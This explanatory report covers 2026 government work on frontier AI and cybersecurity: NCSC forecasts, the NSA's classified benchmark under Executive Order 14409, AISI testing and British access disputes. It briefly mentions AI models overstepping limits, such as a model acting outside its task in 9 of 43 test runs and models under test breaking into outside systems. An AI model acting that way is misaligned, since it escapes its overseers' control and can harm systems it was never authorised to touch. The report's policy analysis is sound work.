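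This fits the forecast about existing techniques very well. It also fits the part of the forecast about criminals misusing penetration-testing tools, but the resellers offer access to models, which is a little different from selling finished hacking tools as a service. The forecast about known flaws looks right too, although the NCSC's examples of weaknesses included forgotten keys and unprotected interfaces, which a patch would not necessarily fix.

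The size of the rise is harder to judge because Martin gives no figures. Victims are also most likely to notice and report noisy attacks. An attacker who used AI quietly, to choose targets or write an exploit, might never appear in the NCSC's evidence. On the other hand, publicity about AI may have made victims quicker to blame it.

Officials had given a different picture three weeks earlier. Martin (2026) wrote in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that vendors were finding far more vulnerabilities but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. The two accounts may be compatible, since AI-assisted attacks can become more common while the total number of attacks stays about the same if attackers are switching tools. The evidence may also have changed during November.

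The period covered by the NCSC's forecast about fully automated attacks hasn't ended, but this is the forecast most likely to prove wrong. The NCSC expected skilled people to remain involved. Since then, GPT-6.2 Astra has taken over a well-protected network without help in AISI's tests, though it started inside the network and nobody was defending it. The forecast is also hard to judge because the NCSC didn't define an "advanced" attack. If a criminal used one of the new frameworks to break into a poorly protected company with no further human input, people could reasonably disagree about whether the forecast had failed.

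Another judgement is too vague to score. The NCSC saw a realistic possibility that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if defences lagged behind or stayed the same. It put the chance at slightly under even and did not say how to measure vulnerability or judge whether defences had lagged, so no outcome could clearly count against it.

### The autumn 2026 assessment

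The NCSC's annual review, published on 3 November, presented the main forecasts from the latest assessment, which looks ahead to 2028. The agency thinks it highly likely that attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files or systems until they pay. The agency also thinks it highly likely that China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in cyber operations by then. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, said China was the country best placed to use AI against British infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026).

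The ransomware forecast names an event, a type of target and a date, so it is more precise than most of the earlier ones. It is also less bold than it sounds, because a single incident with AI-powered malware would fulfil it. Computer Weekly reports that the NCSC handled 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and the organisations around it between January and May 2026, or about 40 a month. Many would not have been ransomware, but at that rate there will be about a thousand incidents in two years. The NCSC will have to say how much of the malware must be the work of AI. If a few lines of AI-written code count, the forecast may already have come true unnoticed.

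The forecast about states will be harder to score, because "routinely" is vague and most of the evidence will be secret. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), a chapter of the annual review, adds that AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency.

RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that in June the NCSC had also forecast that attackers would likely use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale by 2028. By November, the agency was describing something close to this. If the autumn attacks count as "at scale", the forecast came true more than a year early.

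NCSC officials also differ in emphasis on who will benefit most from AI. The annual review says defenders will keep a structural advantage because they own their networks and can change and monitor them. David Chismon, a senior technologist at the agency, has warned that AI will probably help attackers more in the short term, because automated defences aren't yet mature enough to rely on. Both can be right if the balance later shifts towards defenders, but neither the review nor Chismon gives a date.

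Horne's own warning is the hardest to check. He spoke of "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. "Real prospect" isn't on the NCSC's scale, although the agency says it uses the scale for all its predictions.

Testing his warning would also require a consistent count of incidents, which the published figures don't provide. The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026) quotes Horne as saying that the number of nationally significant incidents had held roughly steady since October 2025. Four a week is more than 200 a year, but the annual review counts only 80 in the year to August 2026. The NCSC may have changed what it counts. Until that is clear, these figures are not good evidence of a rise or a fall.

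### What the agencies ask organisations to do

On 22 June 2026, the heads of six cybersecurity bodies in the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint warning. The NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) predicts that frontier models will exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence. It adds: "The timeline is not years, it is months." The agency heads addressed mainly company boards and executives, and asked them to treat cybersecurity as a business risk and give their security teams authority and money.

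The NCSC followed with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) on 1 December, the same day AISI published its Zero Energy results. Its advice, described in KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), is similar to that in the June statement but more specific.

| Subject | Five Eyes, June | NCSC, December |
|---|---|---|
| Internet exposure | Question whether each system needs to be exposed, and isolate those that don't | Remove unnecessary internet access and move many remaining systems behind a login service or company VPN |
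| Patching | Speed it up and put security updates first | Patch internet-facing systems within hours, not days |
| Old systems | Deal with unsupported systems | Replace or disconnect internet-facing systems that staff can't scan, patch or monitor, and meanwhile assume an intruder may be inside |
| Accounts | Limit access, require strong authentication and review permissions | Use passkeys where possible and multi-factor authentication elsewhere |
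| Incidents | Test response plans and assume breaches will happen | Keep tested backups and rehearse the response |

The Five Eyes agencies also urge organisations to use AI in their own defence, for example to find vulnerabilities earlier and watch for unusual behaviour.

The agencies acknowledge that little of this is new. The largest change is the deadline for patches. Patching within hours is hard because a faulty update can stop a system working and many organisations have no staff on duty at night. Taking a system off the internet avoids much of that problem, which helps explain why the NCSC puts that step first.

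The NCSC also forecasts in its December advice that open-weight models with similar hacking abilities will arrive during 2027, based on AISI's estimate that such models trail the leading ones by a few months. This will be fairly easy to check if AISI runs the leading open-weight models on Zero Energy.

### Do the agencies exaggerate, or warn too late?

The charge of exaggeration fits the publicity better than the assessments. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026), which announced the agency's annual review, has a headline saying "UK facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years". The headline omits the probability and turns a forecast of a ransomware attack into "attacks" in general. The headline of ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) does the same, though the summary underneath said "likely". Someone who read only the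 headlines would think the attack was certain, but the NCSC's own wording leaves a 10 to 20% chance that it won't happen.

The agency also stands to gain from alarm. The annual review announced £70 million for a centre that will use AI to look for vulnerabilities across the economy, and £60 million for the first phase of a national network of defensive AI agents. That interest is a reason to read its warnings carefully, but it isn't evidence that they are wrong.

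The clearest misjudgements in the assessments so far have been underestimates. The NCSC was slow to expect that AI would help unskilled people with difficult hacking, and its June forecast for 2028 may have come true within months. It has also repeatedly played down the novelty of the threat. In November it said that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen, and in December it warned readers against concluding that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

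Some of its looser statements are harder to defend. According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC wrote in December that it was "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise a proportion of British company networks. "Possible – perhaps likely" covers a wide range of probabilities, and "a proportion" could mean one network in a hundred or half of them. The Five Eyes' "months" is similarly vague because the agencies never said what would have happened by the end of them. Events since June support the general message, but almost any progress would have supported it.

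The charge that the agencies warned too late has more merit, but they did foresee the general direction in time. The NCSC warned about faster exploitation of known flaws 16 months before the rise it reported from September 2026. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, also told organisations to prepare for a surge of urgent updates as AI found more flaws, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*. By November, Horne could point to large vendors fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and to more than a thousand patches in a month for Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet.

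The assessments were much worse at predicting how fast AI hacking abilities would improve. The third came about 18 months after the second. According to AISI, the length of hacking task that the best model can complete doubles every 4.7 months, so it would grow about fourteenfold between the two assessments. The NCSC now tells organisations that any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date, which would include its own assessment of May 2025.

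The more urgent warnings left little time to act. The Five Eyes statement came less than three months before the autumn rise. That is enough time to tighten access to accounts, but rarely enough to replace an old industrial system. By the time the NCSC published its December advice, all three models in the Zero Energy test were already on the market, although the marketed versions had safeguards that were removed for the test.

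However, an earlier alarm might not have changed much. The annual review says that even state-linked hackers often got in because victims had not installed available patches. Whitehouse argued in 2025 that the industry already knew how to build secure products but lacked the commercial incentive to do it. If he is right, the main obstacle is cost, which a better forecast would not remove. The British government plans to consult on whether technology companies should be liable for breaches caused by insecure products.

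## What part does the NSA play in testing American models?

In June 2026, an executive order gave the NSA's director the job of deciding how good at hacking an AI model must be before the US government gives it special attention. The order is public, but the government has kept most of what followed secret. Much of what journalists have reported since then comes from anonymous sources.

### From protecting AI to testing it

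The NSA set up its AI Security Center in 2023, mainly to protect AI systems. NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* says the centre guards training data and models against attack, theft and damage, with a focus on national security systems and defence contractors. The tasks it lists do not include measuring how useful a model would be to a hacker. The centre has a new name because the federal government now says "super intelligence" instead of "AI". *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts find the term more aspirational than accurate.

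At first, civilians led the testing. In 2024, President Biden's national security memorandum on AI, NSM-25, made the US AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department the main contact for companies whose models the government wanted to test. According to NIST, the institute had 180 days to test at least two frontier models before release, and had to work with the NSA and the Energy Department when planning cyber, nuclear and radiological tests.

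In November 2024 the U.S. AI Safety Institute formed the TRAINS Taskforce, short for Testing Risks of AI for National Security. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the NSA among the first members, along with CISA, the Energy Department, ten of its laboratories and the National Institutes of Health. The institute chaired the taskforce, and the members contributed expertise and took part in tests. The Trump administration turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 but kept the taskforce, which had members from more than ten agencies by May 2026.

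The NSA's role looked likely to grow after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. In May, Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* cited anonymous sources who expected the NSA to run classified tests of models before release. It also relayed a Washington Post report that the spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed about who should evaluate models. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for the intelligence agencies not to have early access to models that could be used for hacking. He also wanted the Commerce Department involved.

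### What Section 3 of the order says

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. Section 3 gave three officials 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a testing process: the Treasury secretary, the secretary of war acting through the NSA's director, and the homeland security secretary acting through CISA's director. They had to consult the White House chief of staff (through the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cyber policy), the president's science and technology adviser, and the Commerce Department (through NIST).

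Under clause (a), these officials must develop a classified benchmark for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company has no right to see its own result. The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science and technology adviser, the head of CISA and others in the Department of War. The Commerce Department is not on the list of those consulted, even though it runs the government's civilian testing body.

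The clause is ambiguous about what the director determines. Read strictly, it lets the director choose the threshold, and any model above it is covered. DiMolfetta interprets it to mean that the director also decides which models meet the threshold. The difference would matter for a model that scored close to the threshold, or that did well on some tests and badly on others.

Clause (b) calls for a voluntary framework under which developers can do three things:

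- ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", under rules that protect the company's secrets
- help the government choose the trusted partners, which get the model early so that they can use it to protect critical infrastructure.

Under clause (c), nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, permit or clearance for new models.

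Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objected that a developer can decline to join the programme but can't refuse the label. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* quotes his complaint that the NSA decides with a "classified benchmark you can't see or contest". He is right about the text of the order. In practice, though, the NSA can hardly test an unreleased model unless the company provides it, so a company that stayed out of the programme could probably avoid the label until release. The NSA could then test the public version, but with its safeguards on unless the company agreed to remove them.

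The White House's *Fact Sheet* describes the benchmark as something "against which industry may assess their models", which suggests companies might run some of the tests themselves. The order, however, mentions only government officials developing and maintaining the process.

The order gives "the Federal Government" access to covered models, but it doesn't specify which agency will test them or what should happen if a model turns out to be dangerous. It gives the NSA clear authority over the threshold, but no exclusive right to test models and no power to stop a release.

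### The 30-day window

Many news reports said the government would get models up to 30 days before release, which readers would naturally take to mean public release. For example, Mitchell (2026) wrote of 30 days to review models "before release" in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*. Breaking Defense wrote that both the government and the trusted partners would get access for 30 days before publication.

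Under the order, the government gets its 30 days with the model before the trusted partners get access. The public gets access later if the developer decides on a general release, and the order sets no minimum time between the partners' access and the public's. If the order had applied to Mythos Preview in April, the government's window would have closed before Anthropic's partner organisations got the model, even though no public release was expected.

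PPC Land reports that an earlier draft already contained the "covered frontier model" category and the voluntary process. Trump was due to sign the draft on 21 May but called off the ceremony hours beforehand. He told reporters that he disliked parts of it and didn't want to endanger America's lead over China. Mitchell reports that he changed his mind after calls from his former AI czar, David Sacks, and other technology leaders.

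The best-documented change is the cut from 90 days to 30. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, by two researchers at the Washington think tank CSIS, found the leaked draft otherwise largely similar to the order. Sacks called the shorter period a "game changer" because companies could take part without delaying their releases.

The government may have lost less time than these numbers suggest. Gizmodo obtained the draft, and its article *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* described access up to 90 days before a model's "wider release". E&E News' *Trump's big AI order could land as soon as Thursday* cited sources who said 90 days before models became public. If those descriptions are exact, the draft counted back from public release, while the signed order counts back from release to partners. If a company gives a model to its partners 60 days before general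 sale, access 30 days before the partners get it is also access 90 days before the public does. However, journalists also described the signed order loosely, so their accounts of the draft may be no more precise.

Thirty days should be enough to run existing tests. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took about 15 hours to complete AISI's hardest cyber range, and evaluators can do several runs at once. But if a model solved all the existing ranges, thirty days would be too short to build a new one, since AISI took five months to build its hardest.

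### The NSA, CAISI and CISA

The order changed the formal position of all three agencies.

| Agency | Position in late 2024 | Position under Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Member of the TRAINS Taskforce | Helps design the benchmark and framework; its director makes the determination |
| CAISI (then the US AI Safety Institute) | Main contact for companies; chair of the taskforce | Not named; NIST, its parent body, advises on the design |
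| CISA | Member of the taskforce | Helps design the benchmark and framework; advises on the determination; helps defenders get covered models |

CAISI still has working relationships with the main American developers, which had already agreed to let it test their models before release. CSIS therefore doubts that the order will change much in practice, and describes it as largely extending an existing arrangement to more agencies.

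The rivalry is harder to document than the division of duties. The most direct evidence is the Washington Post's report in May, which is about a dispute that took place before Trump signed the order. CSIS sees signs of continuing infighting in how the order divides jobs. It also thinks the White House chief of staff's role puts political judgement ahead of technical expertise. That criticism seems overstated, because the chief of staff is consulted only through the National Cyber Director and is not among the people the order lists as advising the NSA on its determination.

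The NSA could sensibly take the classified work on hacking and leave CAISI with unclassified tests and other dangers, such as help with biological weapons, although no published document sets out that split. The order's benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, while the TRAINS Taskforce also deals with chemical, biological, nuclear and other risks. But CAISI was still testing cyber capabilities in July, a month after the order, when it and AISI examined the Chinese model Kimi K3.

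The agencies also cooperate in public. On 20 October the NSA announced joint guidance with CISA, CAISI (by then the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence) and others. It recommends ten practices for handling incidents in which a model under test does something its users did not intend, such as breaking into an outside system. The three agencies can evidently agree on how to test safely, but the guidance doesn't specify which of them tests which models.

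The NSA judges how dangerous covered frontier models are. CISA's main task, set out in Section 2 of the order, is to help federal agencies, local governments and operators of critical infrastructure get security tools, including these models where appropriate. The order's examples are rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which rarely have large security teams.

Some senators wanted civilian agencies to do more. In a letter of 17 November, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2026), they asked the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, to bring CISA, NIST, AI developers and others together on defence. They wanted NIST to write standards and evaluation methods for defensive AI tools, and CISA to speed up the use of those tools. They wrote to Clayton, who oversees the intelligence agencies, because he had become the administration's lead official on AI in October.

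### The June directive and access to "all the models"

On 5 June, three days after the executive order, Trump signed a directive on the government's own use of AI. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) tells defence and intelligence agencies to form "deep, proactive partnerships with industry" and to give their staff the most advanced models without delay. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes this as a shift in priority from governance to speed of adoption.

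The directive also gives the NSA several tasks with deadlines in early October. One is to use its AI Security Center to help willing companies protect their most advanced technology. This help may include sharing threat intelligence, vetting staff, running joint exercises and improving data-centre security. The directive names malicious distillation as one danger, in which a rival trains its own model on a better model's answers.

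The NSA must also help write standard methods for testing AI systems used in national security. The executive order's benchmark measures what a hacker could do with a covered model, while these methods test whether a model an agency wants to use is reliable and secure. A model could do very well on one test and fail the other. The directive calls for publishing the methods only "where appropriate".

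NSPM-11 replaced NSM-25, the Biden memorandum that had made the civilian institute the main contact for testing. The new directive does not mention the Commerce Department. CAISI kept its agreements with companies but lost the presidential instruction that had made it the main contact.

The NSA's interest in models thus goes well beyond testing them to protect the public. At a conference on 27 August, its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said, "We want access to all the models." DiMolfetta points out that "access" could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy on government computers or receiving one for security testing. Kosiba also said that people would have to check that the models' output complied with the law, which suggests he was thinking at least partly of everyday intelligence work. His remark is good evidence that the agency wants broad access, but not that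 companies were giving it unreleased models to test.

The NSA's access to models also depends on decisions made elsewhere in government. Parts of the agency temporarily lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 during the dispute over export controls that began in June.

### Open-weight models

The order does not distinguish between closed and open-weight models, but the framework that followed reportedly does. The White House presented the framework to AI companies in private meetings on 4 August. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which relied on people briefed at the meetings, the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and specifies that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models once they are released.

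This definition is narrower than the one in the order, which mentions only a threshold of cyber capability. If the report is accurate, an open-weight model could do as well as any closed model on the NSA's benchmark and still not count as covered.

The exclusion of open-weight models may not last. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials at the same meetings said they were considering adding them later. A week afterwards, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back* (2026) cited a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include them once they reached the frontier. DiMolfetta's article at the end of August still described them as outside the programme.

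The security case for including open-weight models is strong. Nobody can recall them once they are released, so testing before release matters more for them than for closed models.

A voluntary American scheme would miss many of the best open-weight models because they come from China. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy, a public affairs firm, told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). The agencies can download these models once they are public, as CAISI and AISI did with Kimi K3, but testing them then can only help defenders prepare.

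Including American open-weight models would still give some warning, but it would burden the companies that make them. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) notes that Nvidia, a leading American developer of such models, had staff at the August meetings, and that its chief executive had met Trump the week before. None of the reports shows that Nvidia secured the exclusion, though the timing gives some reason to suspect it.

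### Is the programme running?

The White House nominally met its deadline by announcing on 3 August that the framework was finished, but it did not say when companies would start to use it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). The government has not published the framework.

The people who described the review to Axios said the government would keep the models in high-security environments, limit which employees could use them and log every access. Officials from several agencies would take part, so the NSA would not control all of it. The White House also asked companies to submit versions close to the ones they planned to release. Testing those versions would make the results more relevant, since AISI found that Mythos Preview's abilities changed noticeably between two versions. It would also leave less time to fix a problem before launch.

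Kosiba's remarks on 27 August left it unclear whether the programme had begun. He said there were many conversations with frontier AI companies, but not whether any had provided an unreleased model. The NSA has since been reorganising. *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* (Matishak, 2026) reported, citing anonymous sources, that one of the five new centres would handle AI and that all five should be fully operational by January 2027. It was unclear what would happen to the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, where the AI Security Center is based. The AI Security Center still existed in October, when it took part in the joint guidance, but outsiders don't know which part of the NSA maintains the benchmark.

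Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reports that on 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Clayton and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection and competition regulator. The group is to implement an accord with six frontier AI developers, and Clayton may let the industry create its own body to set safety and security standards, according to Daws (2026) in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. Clayton will also lead discussions of domestic technology and economic policy, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*.

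This puts an intelligence official in charge of AI policy well beyond spying, and makes it less clear who directs the testing. Executive Order 14409 gives the Director of National Intelligence no named role in setting the threshold, so the NSA's director should still set it unless a later order has changed that. If industry writes its own standards, companies may have to satisfy a third set of tests besides the NSA's and CAISI's.

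It is not publicly known whether the NSA has designated any model as covered, or whether any company has used the 30-day window. The clearest recent sign of cooperation came on 2 December, when the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director's office said that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some current cryptography, the mathematics that keeps communications secret. The agencies had consulted the companies and saw no immediate, widespread threat. Companies can report such findings without submitting a model for testing, so the statement doesn't prove that the programme is running.

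## What part do agencies in Britain and other countries play?

In the United States, the head of an intelligence agency uses a secret benchmark to decide how good at hacking a model must be before it gets special attention. Britain divides the work between a civilian institute, AISI, which tests models and publishes many of the results, and the NCSC, which advises the public on how to respond. Other countries' cyber agencies mostly give advice, and several base it on tests done by others. Because the best closed models are American, all foreign agencies, including Britain's, need a company's consent to test one early, and at times in 2026 they have needed the US government's as well.

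### AISI, the NCSC and GCHQ

AISI tests leading models before and after release, and developers use its findings to strengthen their safeguards, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. AISI also publishes what goes wrong, as in its August report that Mythos 5 had acted outside its task in 9 of 43 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) follows up that report.

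The NCSC advises on the design of tests and then turns the results into guidance. It reviewed the security of AISI's hardest cyber range, Zero Energy, and supported the stricter test rules that AISI adopted in October. It published its December guidance on the same day as the Zero Energy results because a company director can't do much with the news that a model finished a simulated attack in 15 hours.

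AISI and the NCSC sometimes write advice together. After AISI's research on multi-step attacks, they published a joint article on how defenders can use AI to make systems harder to break into, to detect and investigate threats, and to automate the response. AISI also refers its readers to the NCSC's list of ten questions for organisations that want to use AI to look for vulnerabilities.

AISI and the NCSC also work together on protecting the models. The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* announces a joint research programme between the two agencies and the science department, and lists the theft of a model's parameters among the dangers. Anyone who stole them could run the model without the company's filters or monitoring.

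GCHQ, the signals-intelligence agency to which the NCSC belongs, is much less visible. In an open letter to business leaders in April 2026, the UK government credited AISI with giving it an "independently verified, robust assessment" of what AI can do, and mentioned GCHQ only as the NCSC's parent body. The NCSC's threat assessments draw on classified intelligence, and GCHQ presumably supplies some of it. What GCHQ's intelligence staff do with frontier models is not public. AISI's published results are therefore the best guide to British testing, but the British state may know more than they contain.

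### Trying the models on government code

AISI's ranges measure what a model can do to a simulated network. In 2026 the Government Cyber Coordination Centre (GC3), a partnership between the NCSC and the science department, by contrast used frontier models to look for flaws in the government's own software. GC3's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month of weekly hackathons in which teams from nine government organisations met in person and worked with specialists from AISI and the NCSC. GC3 gave the teams access to models and let them build their own tools. Each week, the teams could adopt whatever had worked best the week before.

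The teams scanned only code that the government had already published, as it does with most new software. Attackers can read that code too, so fixing its flaws is urgent. Staff had also checked it for secrets before publication, so the teams could send it to American AI companies with little extra review.

GC3 describes three approaches:

- One team passed each collection of code through six AI agents in turn. Each agent challenged the one before it, and one of them downgraded a finding when it discovered that a backup mechanism was in place. A person then checked every line of the result.
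- Another team ran ordinary scanning tools first and gave the model their output as leads. The model read the code itself, looked for ways to combine separate flaws into an attack, and then checked whether each attack would work.
- A third group had audited hundreds of services and condensed the method into five sets of reusable instructions for Anthropic's Claude, so that anyone could repeat the audit in the same way.

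The teams reported 407 findings and spent £13,000 on tokens, about £32 per finding. The worst flaws would have let an attacker get past a login, see private data or run programs on a government machine. Departments fixed all the critical ones, and GC3 found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

The most detailed example concerns an important digital service whose code is on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share their work. When someone commented on a proposed change to the code, an old piece of automation copied text from the comment into a command and ran it. A stranger could therefore run their own commands by posting a specially written comment. GitHub has protections against proposals from unknown contributors, but they didn't apply because the automation was triggered by comments rather than proposals. An attacker might have stolen the automation's credentials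 this way and used them to tamper with the code.

Departments already knew about some of the 407 flaws and had other protections against them. GC3 doesn't say how many findings were critical or how many false alarms the teams threw out. The £13,000 cost excludes staff, although GC3 says staff time to check the findings ran short. GC3 also doesn't compare the results with what the same teams would have found using ordinary tools, so the trial can't show how much the models added.

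The AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a similar exercise on its own research platform, and its results suggest that false alarms can take up a lot of experts' time. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes two weeks of work with several models, which used less than £1,000 of tokens. The engineers tried three methods on a copy of the platform that contained no real data. In the first, a model only read the source code. This produced the most reports marked "high" or "critical", but many turned out to be minor or impossible to exploit, and sorting them took more expert time than either of the other methods did. GC3's teams also worked from source code, so many of their 407 findings may well be minor.

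In one of the other two methods, an agent tested the running system on its own. In the other, a security researcher steered the model and approved each action. Both methods uncovered a flaw in how the platform separated its users. An ordinary user could have reached other people's work and data by chaining five steps. One model found all five for under £150. A basic commercial alarm system detected none of this activity, and a more advanced one detected some of it.

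Both exercises suggest that the choice of model matters less for this kind of defensive work than one might expect. GC3 concluded that many frontier and near-frontier models are about equally good at scanning code when people organise the task well, and every model AISI tried found something worth fixing. This helps governments that can't get the most restricted models. The choice of model matters more for attacks, because the differences between models on AISI's cyber ranges are large.

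GC3 plans a second phase with more departments, more models and unpublished government code. That will be a harder test of the method, and departments will have to decide how much private code to show a foreign company.

### The measures of October 2026

On 12 October the government announced that it would expand this work. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says two pilots "identified and addressed" more than a thousand vulnerabilities. The announcement later calls these "potential" vulnerabilities, which is probably more accurate, given AISI's findings about false alarms.

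Most of the other measures are still at the planning stage. The government will consider strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services such as hospitals and utilities, to deal with AI that escapes human control. It will also look at how organisations could identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. The NCSC and AISI are working out how the state should respond to an incident involving AI agents, because one could spread faster and further than the emergencies governments normally prepare for. The government also promised to support AI verification, meaning ways to check a company's claims about how it built and tested a model, and said it would give details later.

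The NCSC and the science department are also developing a defensive system called Cyber Shield. Expert Insights' *UK Announces AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” As Frontier Model Fears Escalate* reports that it will use frontier AI to find vulnerabilities in old systems and coordinate repairs across the country.

When the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, presented the October measures, he told companies not to release a system if they couldn't control its risks. But AISI depends on those companies' goodwill. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) pointed out five weeks later that AISI has no legal power to make them share a model and would need new legislation to get that power. The US government had been keeping the latest models from AISI a few weeks before Narayan's presentation, but he confirmed that AISI was now testing such models, "following work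 with leading AI developers and the US Government".

### How Britain lost its early access for a time

In early September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI. Kelly (2026) wrote in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release tests. Anthropic said the model was available only to a set of American organisations and that it was working with the US government to widen access.

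On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg. Politico cited an unnamed senior American official, who said the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners got the models, and that this was the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies".

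Even if that had been the policy all along, AISI had still tested Anthropic's earlier models before release. The reasoning resembles that of the June executive order, which gives the US government access to a covered model before the trusted partners get it.

By then the two companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that AISI would not get to test the companies' new models. AISI could presumably have used the public versions, but it would have lost the chance to test the models before release, when a developer can still fix a problem. It would probably also have lost access to the versions without safeguards.

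On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision and that developers could again share models with AISI before release. The White House and the companies did not immediately answer Reuters' questions, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Narayan's statement the next day is official evidence that AISI had the latest models again, but newspapers are the source for the American side of the dispute.

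Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI got its access back after 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper reports. The gap was longer for Mythos 5.1, which AISI had been without for more than a month by 11 October.

Letting the Americans go first is defensible. A model that can break into most networks threatens the United States as much as anyone, and each extra organisation that holds it early could leak it. But British hospitals and banks run much of the same software as American ones, and they need the warning too. The delay also shuts out the government tester that publishes the most, whose results American researchers and companies also rely on.

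Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to depend less on early access. They suggest that it help British firms that test AI systems for customers, and do more research on verification, where a country other than the United States or China could act as an honest broker. AISI already has influence of this kind through Inspect, its free software for running tests, which several other national institutes use. These ideas are sensible, and AISI could pursue them whatever the US government decided. But the British government wouldn't learn from them what a new model could do to its networks before the model was on sale, which is the main reason for pre-deployment testing.

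### Which foreign agencies got the restricted models?

Other governments started in a weaker position than Britain. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and restricted it to selected organisations under Project Glasswing. Britain's AISI tested it at once. Politico then asked eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe about their contact with Anthropic. Only Germany's BSI confirmed that it was in talks, according to The Decoder, and it had not been able to test the model.

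The European Union spent nearly two months trying to get access to Anthropic's Mythos. European Commission officials reportedly travelled to San Francisco in late May to negotiate, according to heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. The article adds that Anthropic had repeatedly cited the danger of misuse as its reason for limiting access. On 1 June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported, citing anonymous sources, that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would join Project Glasswing.

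A day later Anthropic announced about 150 new partners in more than 15 countries. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) doesn't name the partners, but it mentions power, water and healthcare among their industries and says each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model. Anthropic had worked with the US government and others in the weeks before the expansion.

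The only list of countries comes from one anonymous source. Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations* relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic's new partners were in the four Five Eyes countries besides the United States, in three Asian countries (India, Japan and South Korea) and in eight more European ones (Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland). The list also included NATO, ENISA and the South Korean companies Samsung, SK Hynix and SK Telecom. A country being listed doesn't mean that its cyber agency had the model, since the partner there could equally be a power company.

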